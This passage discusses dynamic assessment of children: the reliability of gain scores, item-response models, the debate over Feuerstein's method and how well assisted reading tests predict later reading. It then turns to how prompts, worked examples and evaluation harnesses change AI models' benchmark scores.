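Even when help clearly raises the average score, it can be hard to tell which children gained more. Subtracting the first score from the second combines the chance errors of both and cancels much of what the two scores have in common.

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that comes from real differences between people. If the two tests have the same variance and their errors are unrelated, then

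reliability of the gain = (mean reliability − r) ÷ (1 − r)

where r is the correlation between the first and the second test. Two tests with a reliability of 0.9, which is very good, might correlate at 0.8. The reliability of the gain is then (0.9 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

The same result follows from the variances. Suppose both tests have a standard deviation of 15, and so a variance of 225. With a reliability of 0.9, a tenth of each test's variance is error, which is 22.5 per test and 45 for the two together. With a correlation of 0.8 between the tests, the variance of the gains is 2 × 225 × (1 − 0.8) = 90, so half of it is error.

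This makes comparisons between children risky. The standard error of one child's gain is the square root of 45, or 6.7 points. If Anna gains 12 points and Boris gains 4, the 8-point difference between them has a standard error of 9.5 points, so an examiner could not confidently say that Anna had gained more from the help. Vygotsky's argument depends on such comparisons.

A lower correlation between the tests makes the gain more reliable. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the reliability of the gain would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. A low correlation can be a good sign here, because it may mean that the help has changed how the children rank, though a conventional tester might conclude that the test was unstable.

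The published experiments have the same problem. On Swanson and Howard's rhyming task, the reliabilities were 0.85 without hints and 0.81 with them, and the scores correlated at 0.56. The formula gives a reliability of 0.61 for the gain, and about 0.47 on their other task. In the Dutch experiment it gives between 0.49 and 0.62 for the training group, depending on which reported reliabilities one uses, and at most 0.25 for the patients who neither trained nor practised. These estimates are rough because the groups were small, but none is high enough to justify a decision about an individual.

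Measurement error affects average gains much less than individual ones, since errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out across a group. An experiment can therefore show that help works even if no single child's gain is reliable. Some researchers use the score with help by itself instead of subtracting the score without help. Swanson and Howard do this, although they call the result a "gain score". This score is more reliable than a difference, but it also reflects much of what the child could already do alone.

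### Ceilings and examiners

A test that is too easy for the highest scorers hides their gains. In the Dutch experiment, at least one patient in the training group solved all ten problems on the first test, so their score could not rise, however much the hints had taught them. The groups also had different amounts of room to improve. The patients without training or practice started highest and gained the fewest points, but they gained 41 per cent of the points still available to them, slightly more than the 39 per cent in the practice group. The trained patients gained 52 per cent. As with Vygotsky's reading speeds, the order of the groups can depend on how gains are calculated.

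When the help is open-ended, the result may also depend on who gives it. *Dynamic Assessment of Learning Potential* is a study of agreement between raters, for which researchers filmed 35 young adolescents taking eight of Feuerstein's tests. Raters used the video, 8 to 15 hours for each case, to judge the adolescents' deficient functions and the kinds of mediation the examiner had used. Even perfect agreement would show only that people can describe the same session in the same way. Another examiner might have offered different help and got a different result. To test this, researchers would have to assign similar adolescents at random to several examiners and compare the results, which would be expensive with assessments this long.

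### Item-response models

Some specialists in measurement have tried to solve the problem of gain scores with item-response models, which place people's abilities and the difficulty of problems on the same scale. In the simplest of them, the Rasch model,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A person whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of solving it, and one more unit of ability raises the chance to 73 per cent. For someone already two units above the problem, another unit raises it only from 88 to 95 per cent. In the model, both are the same gain in ability, although the first person will gain many more points on the test. The model therefore corrects for the way raw scores bunch near the ceiling.

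Embretson extended this approach to tests that include help. In her model, performance before the help depends on initial ability, and performance afterwards also depends on a second quantity, modifiability. The model estimates the two together and gives a margin of error for each person's result, so a tester can see when a difference between two children is too small to interpret.

However, no model can estimate one person's modifiability precisely from only ten problems. If someone solves all ten after help, the results show only the minimum they could have gained. The model also assumes that help makes every problem easier by the same amount for a given person. If a patient learns from the hints how to mirror a shape but not how to resize one, a single figure for modifiability will misrepresent what the patient learned.

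### The dispute over Feuerstein's method

Feuerstein's approach is the hardest to reconcile with this kind of measurement. In 1992 the American psychologists Craig Frisby and Jeffery Braden attacked it in the *Journal of Special Education*, and Tzuriel (1992) replied in the same issue with *The dynamic assessment approach*. According to Tzuriel, they treated what Feuerstein called cognitive processes as matters of personality and motivation, implied that ordinary tests already measure them, and described Feuerstein's tasks as tests of "social intelligence". Tzuriel answered that they had misunderstood the structure of the tasks, ignored recent evidence that the method was reliable and valid, and judged Feuerstein by the standards of a theory he did not hold.

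Frisby and Braden had some reason to bring in personality. The list of deficient functions includes impulsive exploration and a lack of need for precision, which sound as much like temperament as thinking. But if impulsiveness lowers a child's score on an ordinary test, you can't tell that from the score. An examiner can find out by slowing the child down and seeing whether the answers improve.

The reply about standards is only partly convincing. Feuerstein did not want to rank people, so it would be unfair to dismiss his battery for lacking norms. But he did claim that mediation changes the structure of a person's thinking, and he and his colleagues say such a change should be fairly permanent and spread to other tasks. Researchers of any philosophy can check this by testing people again months later on different problems and comparing them with others who had no mediation.

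Feuerstein's belief that everyone is modifiable would be much harder to test. He and his colleagues say that an examiner should never take the results of a session as the limit of what the person could gain, because another kind of help might achieve more at another time. Valsiner made the same point about the grandmother who taught a child to read. It is a sensible warning against giving up on a child, but it also means that no failure could count against the theory.

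Tzuriel continued to defend the method. In *Dynamic assessment of young children* (2000), he described mediation as more effective than a ladder of hints, but still treated reliability and cost as crucial issues. If he is right, mediation may be the better way to teach. A tester might still prefer the ladder, because two children's results are easier to interpret when both had the same help.

The main justification for the long sessions was that they would show teachers what to do next, but in 2018 Elliott and colleagues found little evidence that they did. They cite a review by Kearns and Fuchs of 50 studies in which struggling pupils had training in cognitive skills, alone or together with lessons in school subjects. Few of the studies showed that the cognitive training worked, and fewer still showed that it worked without the lessons. Even if an examiner is right that a child explores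 problems impulsively, working on the impulsiveness may not improve the child's reading.

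## Whether assisted scores predict better than ordinary ones

An assisted test that does little to guide teaching could still be worth the time if it predicted a pupil's progress better than an ordinary test. Vygotsky told an audience in 1933 that the size of a child's zone mattered more for progress at school than the child's IQ, but he gave no figures. Other researchers have since collected data, mostly on young children learning to read.

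### What a second score can add

A school that already uses an ordinary test will want to know how much adding an assisted score would improve its forecasts. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity and usually express it as extra variance explained. The share of variance in a later result that a test explains is the square of the correlation between the two.

Suppose a school gives its six-year-olds one reading test without help and another with help, and measures their reading again two years later. Each early score correlates at 0.6 with later reading, and the two correlate at 0.7 with each other. The unaided score alone explains 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variation in later reading. If r is the correlation of each score with later reading and c is their correlation with each other, the two together explain

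explained variance = 2r² ÷ (1 + c)

This comes to 0.72 ÷ 1.7, so adding the assisted score raises the explained variance from 36 to about 42 per cent.

The assisted test adds only six points in this example, even though it predicts as well as the unaided one. If the school had started with the assisted test, the unaided test would also have added six points, because the second test adds only what the first missed. The more strongly the two tests correlate, the less the second one adds. It would add two points if the correlation between them were 0.9, and 19 points if it were 0.3.

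An improvement of six points also doesn't prove that the help improved the prediction. Two unaided tests with the same correlations would reach 42 per cent as well, because two tests measure a child's reading more accurately than one. Researchers can reduce this problem by controlling for several ordinary tests at once. In mathematics, for example, Fuchs, Compton and colleagues (2008), in *Dynamic Assessment of Algebraic Learning in Predicting Third Graders' Development*, tested 122 pupils on language, nonverbal reasoning, attention, calculation and word problems, and on how well they learned some algebra with help.

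In the reading example, the assisted and unaided scores correlate equally with later reading. If they also have the same spread, these correlations cancel out in the zone itself, which is the assisted score minus the unaided one. The zone then has zero correlation with later reading, so a school could not predict later reading by ranking all its pupils by zone. Adding the zone to the unaided score still raises the explained variance to 42 per cent, because the two together give the assisted score. Children with large zones tend to have low unaided scores, so the zone is informative only among children who do equally well alone, like Vygotsky's pair with a mental age of eight.

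### What the reviews found

In *Dynamic Testing*, Grigorenko and Sternberg (1998) compared the evidence for each of the main approaches with its supporters' claims. They concluded that dynamic testing had great potential that nobody had yet fully realised.

Ten years later Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of how well assisted tests predict achievement. Dixon, Oxley and Nash (2022), in *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?*, report that the review found assisted and ordinary tests correlated about equally with achievement, and that assisted scores explained some variation in achievement that ordinary scores did not. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2023), in *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills and their implications*, report that it found assisted tests predicted better. Both summaries could be right if only some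 of the assisted tests predicted better. Wood and colleagues add that prediction was stronger when examiners followed a script than when they adapted their help to the child.

Dixon's group also reviewed 18 studies of later reading. Each followed children over time and reported how much an assisted score added to a forecast from static tests. Most tested either decoding (working out a written word from the sounds of its letters) or phonological awareness (noticing and manipulating the sounds in spoken words). According to Wood and colleagues, assisted tests of these skills explained a further 1 to 21 per cent of the variation in later word reading. The median was about 5 per cent, close to the six points in the invented example.

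The newest review, by Wood and colleagues, appeared in *SAGE Open* in November 2024. It covers 35 studies that gave children aged 4 to 10 an assisted test of word reading skills and reported its correlation with a measure of word reading. Wood, Biggs and Molnar (2024) combined 192 such correlations in a companion analysis, *Dynamic assessments of word reading skills*, and found an average of 0.49.

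Ordinary tests correlate with reading about as strongly as assisted tests, for which the correlation was 0.49. Wood and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which unaided tests taken in kindergarten correlated with later reading at 0.50 to 0.52 for knowledge of letters, 0.53 to 0.57 for decoding and 0.42 or 0.43 for awareness of individual sounds. The comparison may favor the assisted tests, because the 35 studies were not required to measure reading at a later date, and a score from the same month is usually easier to predict than one from two years ahead.

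Vygotsky cared about how the zone compared with IQ, which none of these results address. One of the few direct comparisons comes from Wilma Resing's research on Dutch primary pupils with disabilities. Navarro and Lara (2017), in *Dynamic Assessment of Reading Difficulties*, report that after she controlled for verbal IQ, assisted scores explained a further 13 per cent of the variation in achievement in subjects such as reading and writing, and 14 per cent of the variation in teachers' ratings. These figures are well above the median of 5 per cent, but verbal IQ is a weaker control. It leaves out much of what a reading test would have shown about the same children, and the assisted scores could pick up some of that.

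Frey and Niileksela (2026), in *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement*, describe a more recent and less encouraging experiment, in which people solved figural analogies with feedback from a person, feedback from a computer or no feedback. Those who got feedback did better, especially when it came from a person, but their scores predicted academic performance no better than the scores of those who got none.

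Adding an assisted score to ordinary test scores often improves a forecast, usually by a little, but there is no good evidence that assisted scores could replace ordinary tests. The figures therefore support a more modest claim than Vygotsky's.

### Finding the children who will struggle

Schools often need to identify the children likely to develop a reading disorder, so that they can give them extra lessons early, more than they need to predict each child's score. Two figures describe how well a test does this. Sensitivity is the share of children with the disorder whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of children without it whom the test clears.

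If 30 of 200 first-graders will develop a reading disorder, a test with 80 per cent sensitivity will flag 24 of them and miss six. If its specificity is also 80 per cent, it will wrongly flag 34 of the other 170 children. Fewer than half of the 58 children flagged will develop the disorder. Lowering the cut-off score would flag fewer children but miss more of those who need help.

Because a school can improve one figure by letting the other get worse, researchers also report the area under the curve, or AUC. If you pick at random one child who will develop the disorder and one who will not, the AUC is the chance that the first child's score indicates the greater risk. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Researchers usually call values from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable and from 0.8 to 0.9 excellent.

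Dixon and colleagues found 15 studies that used assisted tests in this way. All tested children or teenagers, reported classification accuracy and gave teaching or feedback that the children had a chance to use. Twelve followed children over time, and the median study had 158 participants. Assisted tests sometimes classified children at least as accurately as a set of ordinary tests, but using both kinds was slightly more accurate than using either alone.

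Bridges and Catts compared the same kind of task with and without help, which makes their comparison unusually direct. Kindergarten children had to remove a sound from a word, as in saying "cat" without the "c". The researchers then checked how well each version predicted which children would score in the bottom quarter on a reading test seven or eight months later. The AUC was 0.61 for the unaided task and 0.69 for the assisted one, which is better but still just short of what researchers call acceptable.

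Donald Compton and his colleagues used a much stronger set of ordinary tests, covering word reading, the speed of naming digits, phonological awareness and vocabulary. They also taught first-graders three strategies for reading nonsense words and recorded how well the children learned them. With the assisted score included, the tests predicted reading disorder at the end of second grade with an AUC of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 91 per cent. The assisted score improved the classification significantly, but so did five weeks of tracking the children's progress in class. A school that did not want to wait five weeks could therefore use a single session with help, but the result also suggests that other ways of observing a child learn may work just as well.

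### Two studies that followed the same children

Anna Gellert and Carsten Elbro, who work in Denmark, wanted a reading test for children who cannot yet read. They invented letters, so no child knew them beforehand. A child might learn that a diamond shape stands for the sound "m", and then have to combine it with another new symbol to read "ma". The score reflects how well the child learns and combines the symbols. Having practised the alphabet at home gives a child less of an advantage than it would on an ordinary letter test.

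The children took the assisted test at the end of kindergarten and again in November of first grade, after formal reading lessons had begun. Gellert and Elbro used the scores to predict who would have trouble reading accurately in second grade, controlling for ordinary tests of word reading, letter knowledge, phonological awareness and naming speed. According to Dixon and colleagues, the kindergarten scores explained a further 3 to 5 per cent of the variation in who had difficulties, and the first-grade scores a further 1 to 3 per cent.

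The assisted score added less later on because the ordinary tests had become better at telling children apart. Before reading lessons begin, most children can read hardly any words, so nearly all of them score close to zero on an ordinary test. This floor effect hides the difference between children who will learn quickly and those who will not. A few months of lessons spread the scores out, and the ordinary test then shows how much each child has learned. This fits Vygotsky's complaint that ordinary tests miss abilities that are still maturing, but it also suggests that, for a skill schools teach every day, an ordinary test may soon predict as well as an assisted one.

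Douglas Petersen and his colleagues followed their pupils for longer, from the start of kindergarten to the end of fifth grade. Their assisted test involved teaching children to read four nonsense words. They controlled for scores on unaided tests of letter identification and phonological awareness, and analysed White and Hispanic pupils separately. In their earlier report on the same children, 77 per cent of the Hispanic pupils were still learning English. The table shows how much variation in later reading disorder the assisted score explained beyond the unaided scores.

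| Pupils | Second grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7% | 2% |
| Hispanic | 5% | 14% |

The assisted score made a significant difference at every grade for the Hispanic pupils, but only through second grade for the White pupils. Ordinary tests alone reached an acceptable AUC for the White pupils, while the forecast for the Hispanic pupils reached that level only with the assisted score included.

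A plausible explanation is that the ordinary kindergarten tests partly measured how much English a child had already encountered. This earlier exposure would matter less after several years in English-speaking classrooms, but how easily the children learned to connect letters and sounds would still matter. Vygotsky had made a similar argument about children from homes without books. But the study controlled for only two ordinary tests, and a fuller set might have reduced the 14 per cent considerably. The two groups may also have differed in family income or in the schools they attended.

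### When help adds most

Assisted scores seem to improve prediction most when the help and the later outcome concern the same skill. In the studies that Dixon and colleagues reviewed, tests that taught decoding usually classified future readers better than tests of phonological awareness. Swanson's assisted tests of working memory did much worse. In one analysis, three scores from them correctly identified between 4 and 15 per cent of the children with a reading disorder. Navarro and Lara cite Hamers and colleagues, who similarly found that a learning test with reading content correlated more strongly with pupils' reading than an IQ test or a general learning test did.

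This pattern does not fit well with Vygotsky's theory, which was about broad mental functions. If children's assisted scores on a puzzle reflected maturing functions that all schoolwork depends on, those scores should predict reading reasonably well. The evidence fits a narrower account, in which children who learn to decode easily during a test also learn to decode easily in class.

Wood and colleagues found that tests with graded hints correlated more strongly with word reading than tests in which the examiner taught for a while and then retested the child. Correlations were also stronger for tests that used nonsense words rather than real ones, perhaps because a child may recognise a real word by sight without decoding it. They did not differ significantly between tests given by a computer and by a person, or between tests using familiar letters and invented symbols.

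The advantage of graded hints is hard to interpret. If Embretson is right that counting hints mainly measures the ability a child started with, hint scores could correlate more strongly with reading for that reason, yet add no more to a prediction that already includes an unaided test. Dixon and colleagues found no clear difference between the two formats in how well they identified children with a reading disorder.

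How examiners score the help can matter more than the test's format. O'Connor and Jenkins taught children at the start of first grade to split words into parts, such as "c" and "at". Replacing an ordinary phonological score with the total from this assisted test hardly changed the forecast, but using the number of attempts each child needed to master the task reduced false alarms from 26 to 9. As with Mina's ten hints, a total doesn't always show how quickly a child learned.

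Caffrey and her co-authors found that assisted tests predicted achievement more accurately for pupils with disabilities than for disadvantaged or typically developing pupils. Navarro and Lara studied 60 Spanish pupils aged 9 to 16 with reading difficulties. They also found a difference between groups: an assisted reading test predicted attitudes to reading and participation in class better for pupils with intellectual or learning disabilities than for socially disadvantaged pupils. However, each group had only 16 to 24 pupils, and the assisted test was compared with a scale of personal and social adjustment, so the study provides little evidence on whether assisted scores predict better than scores from an ordinary reading test.

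Assisted tests predict less well for disadvantaged pupils, although supporters often recommend them for children who have had fewer chances to learn. One possible reason, as Ignjatović-Savić warned, is that a session with a skilled adult may be a poor guide to the progress of a child who gets little such help on other days. Petersen's Hispanic pupils were in a different position if their main obstacle in kindergarten was unfamiliar English, because school gradually taught them the language.

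### A language disorder or an unfamiliar language

The same problem arises when a speech therapist must decide whether a bilingual child has a language disorder. Suppose a six-year-old who speaks Spanish at home knows few of the words on an English vocabulary test. The child may have difficulty learning language, or may not have heard those words. Both kinds of children would get the same low score on an ordinary test. If the therapist takes the score as evidence of a disorder, many healthy children will be misdiagnosed, so the test will have low specificity.

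An assisted test is meant to tell a language disorder from a lack of exposure by teaching the child something new. The therapist might explain several unfamiliar words during a game and ask for them again later. A child who quickly learns to use them probably lacked exposure, while one who still confuses them after repeated teaching is more likely to have a disorder. Caffrey's review reported that assisted measures could distinguish bilingual children with a language disorder from those without one.

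The research behind this use is still thin. Orellana and Wada (2019), in *The Use of Dynamic Assessment for the Diagnosis of Language Disorders*, searched for studies up to August 2017 and could include only six in their meta-analysis. All six used the test, teach and retest format, so they do not establish whether graded hints would work as well or better. Combining studies also leaves it hard to decide who really has a disorder. Researchers have to compare the assisted test with another diagnosis, and if that diagnosis relies on ordinary tests in the child's weaker language, a correct result from the assisted test may look like a mistake.

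The evidence on reading shows why both kinds of error matter. In the earlier report, Petersen's group predicted reading disorder at the end of first grade. An ordinary measure of reading had a sensitivity of 33 to 36 per cent for Hispanic pupils, compared with 50 or 51 per cent for the whole sample. The assisted measures reached 87 to 100 per cent for Hispanic pupils. High sensitivity is not enough by itself, because a test that flagged every pupil would reach 100 per cent. Dixon and colleagues say that adding the assisted test did not raise specificity for these pupils above 80 per cent, so a school would still have flagged at least one in five of those without the disorder.

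Help in an unfamiliar language can also be hard to use. All the assisted tests in Dixon and colleagues' review used either the language of the school or an unfamiliar writing system, and none used the bilingual children's home language. A child who fails to learn from an English explanation may have trouble with the task or with the explanation. Giving the hints in both languages would help testers tell which.

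### Whether the results improve teaching

A better forecast is useful if a school can act on it. If an assisted test identifies a future poor reader whom the ordinary tests missed, that child can start extra lessons a year earlier. If it takes a child off the list for those lessons, the school can give the place to someone else. These benefits depend only on accuracy, so the test does not have to show why a child struggles.

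The accuracy of an ordinary or assisted test also depends partly on what the school does with the result. Elliott and colleagues give the example of Olivia, who has low scores on ordinary tests but does well with help. She will probably go on struggling if her schooling doesn't change, and the assisted test will then appear to have been wrong. But if the school gives her the kind of support she had during the test, she may do well, which would make the ordinary test appear wrong. The American psychologist Carl Haywood argued in 1993 that predicting failure was never a worthy aim, and that psychologists needed tests that would show how to prevent it.

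To check whether assisted tests help struggling pupils, researchers could randomly assign half of them to be tested with help and half without, then give teachers recommendations based on the results. If the first group was reading better than the second a year later, the assisted test would have been worth the extra effort. In 2003 Elliott called for controlled comparisons of this kind, which would need to show that teachers used the recommendations and that pupils made gains they would not have made anyway. Fifteen years later he and his colleagues reported that nobody had published such a comparison and that few educational psychologists used assisted tests.

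Specialists disagree about what such a study would find. Cecil Reynolds and Sally Shaywitz have argued that children fail at reading for different reasons, so a teacher needs to know each child's mental strengths and weaknesses to choose the right remedy. Jack Fletcher replies that there is little evidence that lessons matched to such profiles work better. He thinks the best evidence is for adapting lessons to children's strengths and weaknesses in school subjects.

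If Fletcher is right, an assisted reading test is more likely to help a teacher than a session with abstract puzzles. A teacher who learns that a child can read "vop" after one explanation but cannot manage "vope" after five knows what to practise next. This is only a reason to expect some benefit. Frey and Niileksela wrote in October 2026 that there was less evidence for the practical consequences of dynamic testing than for its predictions. They listed as an open question whether teachers could use a child's difficulty in learning during a test to choose better methods.

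### The case for ordinary tests

Ordinary tests have a long record of successful prediction, and no assisted test has a comparable one. Frey and Niileksela cite a study by Ian Deary and colleagues in which general intelligence at 11 correlated at 0.81 with educational attainment at 16. They also cite a meta-analysis of 240 studies and more than 100,000 people in which intelligence correlated at 0.54 with school grades. These correlations correspond to about 66 per cent of the variation in attainment and 29 per cent of the variation in grades. Deary's group calculated general intelligence from a whole set of tests, so a school that gave a single test should expect a correlation lower than 0.81.

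Ordinary tests may predict success partly because institutions use them to select people. Sternberg (2001) notes that many psychologists have regarded IQ as the best single predictor of success in Western societies, but that entry to courses and careers also depends on school-based tests. If a high score gets someone into university, the score will correlate with later success partly because of that admission. This objection is weaker when the outcome is school grades in the next few years, unless the school has already sorted pupils by their scores.

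The relationship between ability and achievement can also change with schooling. Frey and Niileksela report that in a sample of more than 10,000 American pupils, the relationship was weaker after the COVID-19 pandemic than before, particularly among pupils of lower ability. Elliott's point about Olivia therefore applies to ordinary tests as well, though they have predicted achievement well in many more schools and countries than assisted tests have.

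Ordinary tests also have the advantage of standard conditions. When every child takes the same test in the same way, a psychologist can compare one pupil with thousands of others, and even a little help can distort the comparison. According to a 1984 meta-analysis cited by te Nijenhuis (2007), practice raises intelligence scores by 0.25 of a standard deviation, or about 4 points on a modern IQ scale, and additional coaching raises them by 0.51, or about 8 points. An examiner who helped one child more than another could easily create a difference of that size, though scripted hints reduce the problem.

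Assisted tests also take longer. Most of those in the reading studies took 15 to 20 minutes per child, so a teacher would need seven and a half to ten hours to test a class of 30 individually. The whole class can take some ordinary tests together in one lesson. Since the assisted score typically adds about 5 per cent to the variation explained, a school might reasonably prefer to spend those hours teaching.

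The strongest argument for ordinary tests is that past learning is evidence of how well a child learns, even if, as Vygotsky objected, past learning is all the tests show. Sternberg (2017), in *Context-sensitive cognitive and educational testing*, places intelligence tests and school achievement tests on a single continuum, because nearly all of them require some knowledge that Western schools teach. A ten-year-old's vocabulary comes from thousands of conversations and lessons in which other people helped, so it reflects a much larger sample of how the child responds to teaching than 20 minutes with an examiner can provide.

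This would explain why assisted scores add most before reading lessons begin and less afterwards, when an ordinary test can measure the results of several months of teaching. But the argument fails when children have not had similar chances to learn, because their past learning is then not a fair guide to how well they learn. A child who has just arrived in an English-speaking school, for example, has not had the same lessons as the others. For that child, a short assisted session may be the only comparable sample of learning the school has. A school could therefore give everyone the ordinary tests and keep the assisted ones for children who score poorly and whose earlier opportunities were unusual or unknown.

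## Experiments on AI models given different kinds of help

In tests of AI models, as in the tests of children that Vygotsky criticized, a low score may reflect the conditions of the test. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Testers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. A model may fail a task because it is unable to do it, or because it misread the question, ran out of time or lost track of its earlier work.

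Elicitation is everything a tester does to get a model to show what it can do, from wording the prompt (the text the model receives) to training the model further. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score with minimal elicitation and its score with more. If a model solves 40 per cent of a set of problems when the tester only states them, and 65 per cent after the tester improves the prompt and gives it a calculator, the gap is 25 percentage points.

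The gap between unaided and aided performance is easier to measure in models than in children. A model normally keeps nothing from one session to the next unless someone saves it, so a tester can set the same problem with and without help, in either order, without practice affecting the results. Practice accounted for much of the improvement among the Dutch psychiatric patients.

### A reworded prompt

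The mildest kind of help is a change in the prompt's wording. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that large models solved many more arithmetic problems when the prompt included the phrase "Let's think step by step". The phrase contains no information about how to solve any particular problem, but it led the models to write out intermediate steps, which they could evidently already produce.

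Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, took an idea from research on children. A child may fail a test because of its task demands, which are difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested, such as having to remember a long instruction. They expected these demands to hold back weak models more than strong ones.

Researchers tested 13 openly available models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and gave each task in a more and a less demanding form. One task used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". The more demanding form asked the model which sentence was more grammatical, while the less demanding form checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. In another task, the model had to continue a pattern of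 digits. In the more demanding form it wrote the answer itself, and in the less demanding form the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to a list of possible answers.

Models generally did better on the less demanding form, and on three of the four kinds of task the gap was significantly larger for smaller models. On the fourth, which consisted of trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer, the trend was the same but not significant. Hu and Frank also tested ten versions of one model, saved at different stages of its training, on two of the tasks. On both, the less demanding form revealed the ability earlier in training.

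Part of the gap on the trick questions could come from guessing. A model that guesses between two answers will be right half the time, but it will hardly ever write the right answer without being shown the options, so a weak model would seem to have a hidden ability that it lacks. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing gives 50 per cent in both forms.

Developers have since trained models to reason without the prompting used in 2022. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before they reply, according to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Testers can now often set the amount of reasoning directly instead of asking for it in the prompt.

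With small models, asking for reasoning can even do harm. *Caliper* (2026) compares several prompts on questions about the effects of interventions. One of them asks for step-by-step causal reasoning. These are the results on the easier of two versions of the questions:

| Model | Correct with a direct question | Correct with the step-by-step prompt | Unusable answers with the step-by-step prompt |
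|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 62.0% | 44.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.2% | 16.8% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6% | 46.8% | 14.6% |

More elicitation doesn't always raise a model's score. Much of the fall here probably came from unscorable answers rather than worse reasoning. A tester who looked only at the middle column might still conclude that Qwen2.5-7B understood almost nothing about interventions, although it answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly when asked directly.

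### Worked examples in the prompt

A tester can also show a model a few solved problems before giving it a new one, much as some of Vygotsky's examiners demonstrated a solution. Cui and Sachan (2025), in *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning*, used this method to sort problems into three groups for each model: those it solves alone, those it solves only after seeing examples, and those it fails either way. They call the second group the model's zone of proximal development, although Vygotsky's zone was a distance in years rather than a set of problems.

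The researchers tested eight models from the LLaMA family, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on school maths problems and on judging whether a text is for, against or neutral towards something. The size of the second group depends on which examples the model sees, so for each problem they collected candidates and chose, one at a time, those that most raised the probability the model gave to the correct answer. With these examples, a model with 8 billion parameters could compete with two 70-billion-parameter models on the maths problems.

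No tester could choose examples this way in a real test, because it requires knowing the answer. A practical method, which picks solved problems similar to the new one, fell short of the best-case accuracy by around 20 per cent on average. Cui and Sachan accept that even their choices were not the best possible, so they measured only a minimum for each model's zone. Valsiner said the same of any attempt to measure a child's zone.

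Choosing examples by their effect on the correct answer also raises the old objection about copying again. The texts have only three possible labels, so if the right one is "against", several examples labelled "against" may push the model towards that answer without helping it understand the text. Some problems could be in the second group for this reason. The maths results are more convincing, since examples are less likely to push a model towards the right number in this way.

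Examples can also make a model fail a problem that it solves alone. With the practical method, such failures lowered accuracy by up to 14 per cent on the maths problems and up to 18 per cent on the texts. For one of the largest models, the examples did more harm than good. A total score with examples therefore combines two opposite effects, and a tester can separate them only by comparing results on the same problems with and without help.

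The models differed more in which problems they solved only with examples than in which they solved alone. Cui and Sachan compared the sets of maths problems solved by each pair of models, calculating how much of the smaller set was also in the other. The average was 84 per cent for problems solved alone and 58 per cent for problems solved only with examples. They conclude that each model has its own zone. The size of the sets may explain part of the difference, because two large sets drawn from the same problems will overlap more by chance than two small ones.

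Cui and Sachan could partly predict whether examples would help a language model. They used an item-response model with a separate term for how much a language model gains from examples, similar to Embretson's modifiability. The item-response model predicted success with examples from the text of a problem alone, with an AUC of 0.82 for maths and 0.66 for the other task. They then gave examples only for the maths problems where it predicted a benefit. For six of the eight language models, this could match or beat the accuracy of always giving examples, with shorter prompts.

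### A harness

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It doesn't change the model, but it determines what information the model gets and what actions the model can take at each step. On long tasks, the harness can matter more than anything in the prompt.

In September 2026 ARC Prize, an organisation that designs benchmarks, published two scores for one OpenAI model on the same day. The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and scores compare a player's efficiency with that of human testers. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness.

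The Standard harness works the same way for every developer's models. It carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long, a technique known as compaction. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
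|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two published figures come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is nearly as large when the setting is the same. It is 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". The Provider Adapter was also 34 to 60 per cent cheaper at every setting, so the higher scores did not depend on spending more. With the Standard harness, the model did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the notes, which the Standard harness keeps.

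OpenAI had investigated this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the history once the record passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game repeatedly. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an obvious interest in showing that a benchmark underrates its product, but ARC Prize's own results with the later model support its findings.

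Neither change gave the model any information about the games. The Provider Adapter removes a handicap, while the Standard harness resembles a test in which a child has to forget how they reached each step. ARC Prize nevertheless defends the Standard harness as the fairest way to compare models from different developers, and thinks a sufficiently general AI should cope with it. Scores from the two harnesses measure different things, so comparing them directly is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the press compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. The comparable figure for Astra was 62.7 per cent, still a very large improvement.

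Other harnesses give so much help that their scores are a poor measure of the model's own ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize describes as having human intelligence built in and which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games in April 2026. A month later, a general-purpose harness with memory and the ability to run code scored 5.2 per cent on the same games. The entries may have used different models, but the first shows that people can get a high score by putting their own work into a harness, like an examiner who solves most of the puzzle for the child.

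### Three harnesses on the same tasks

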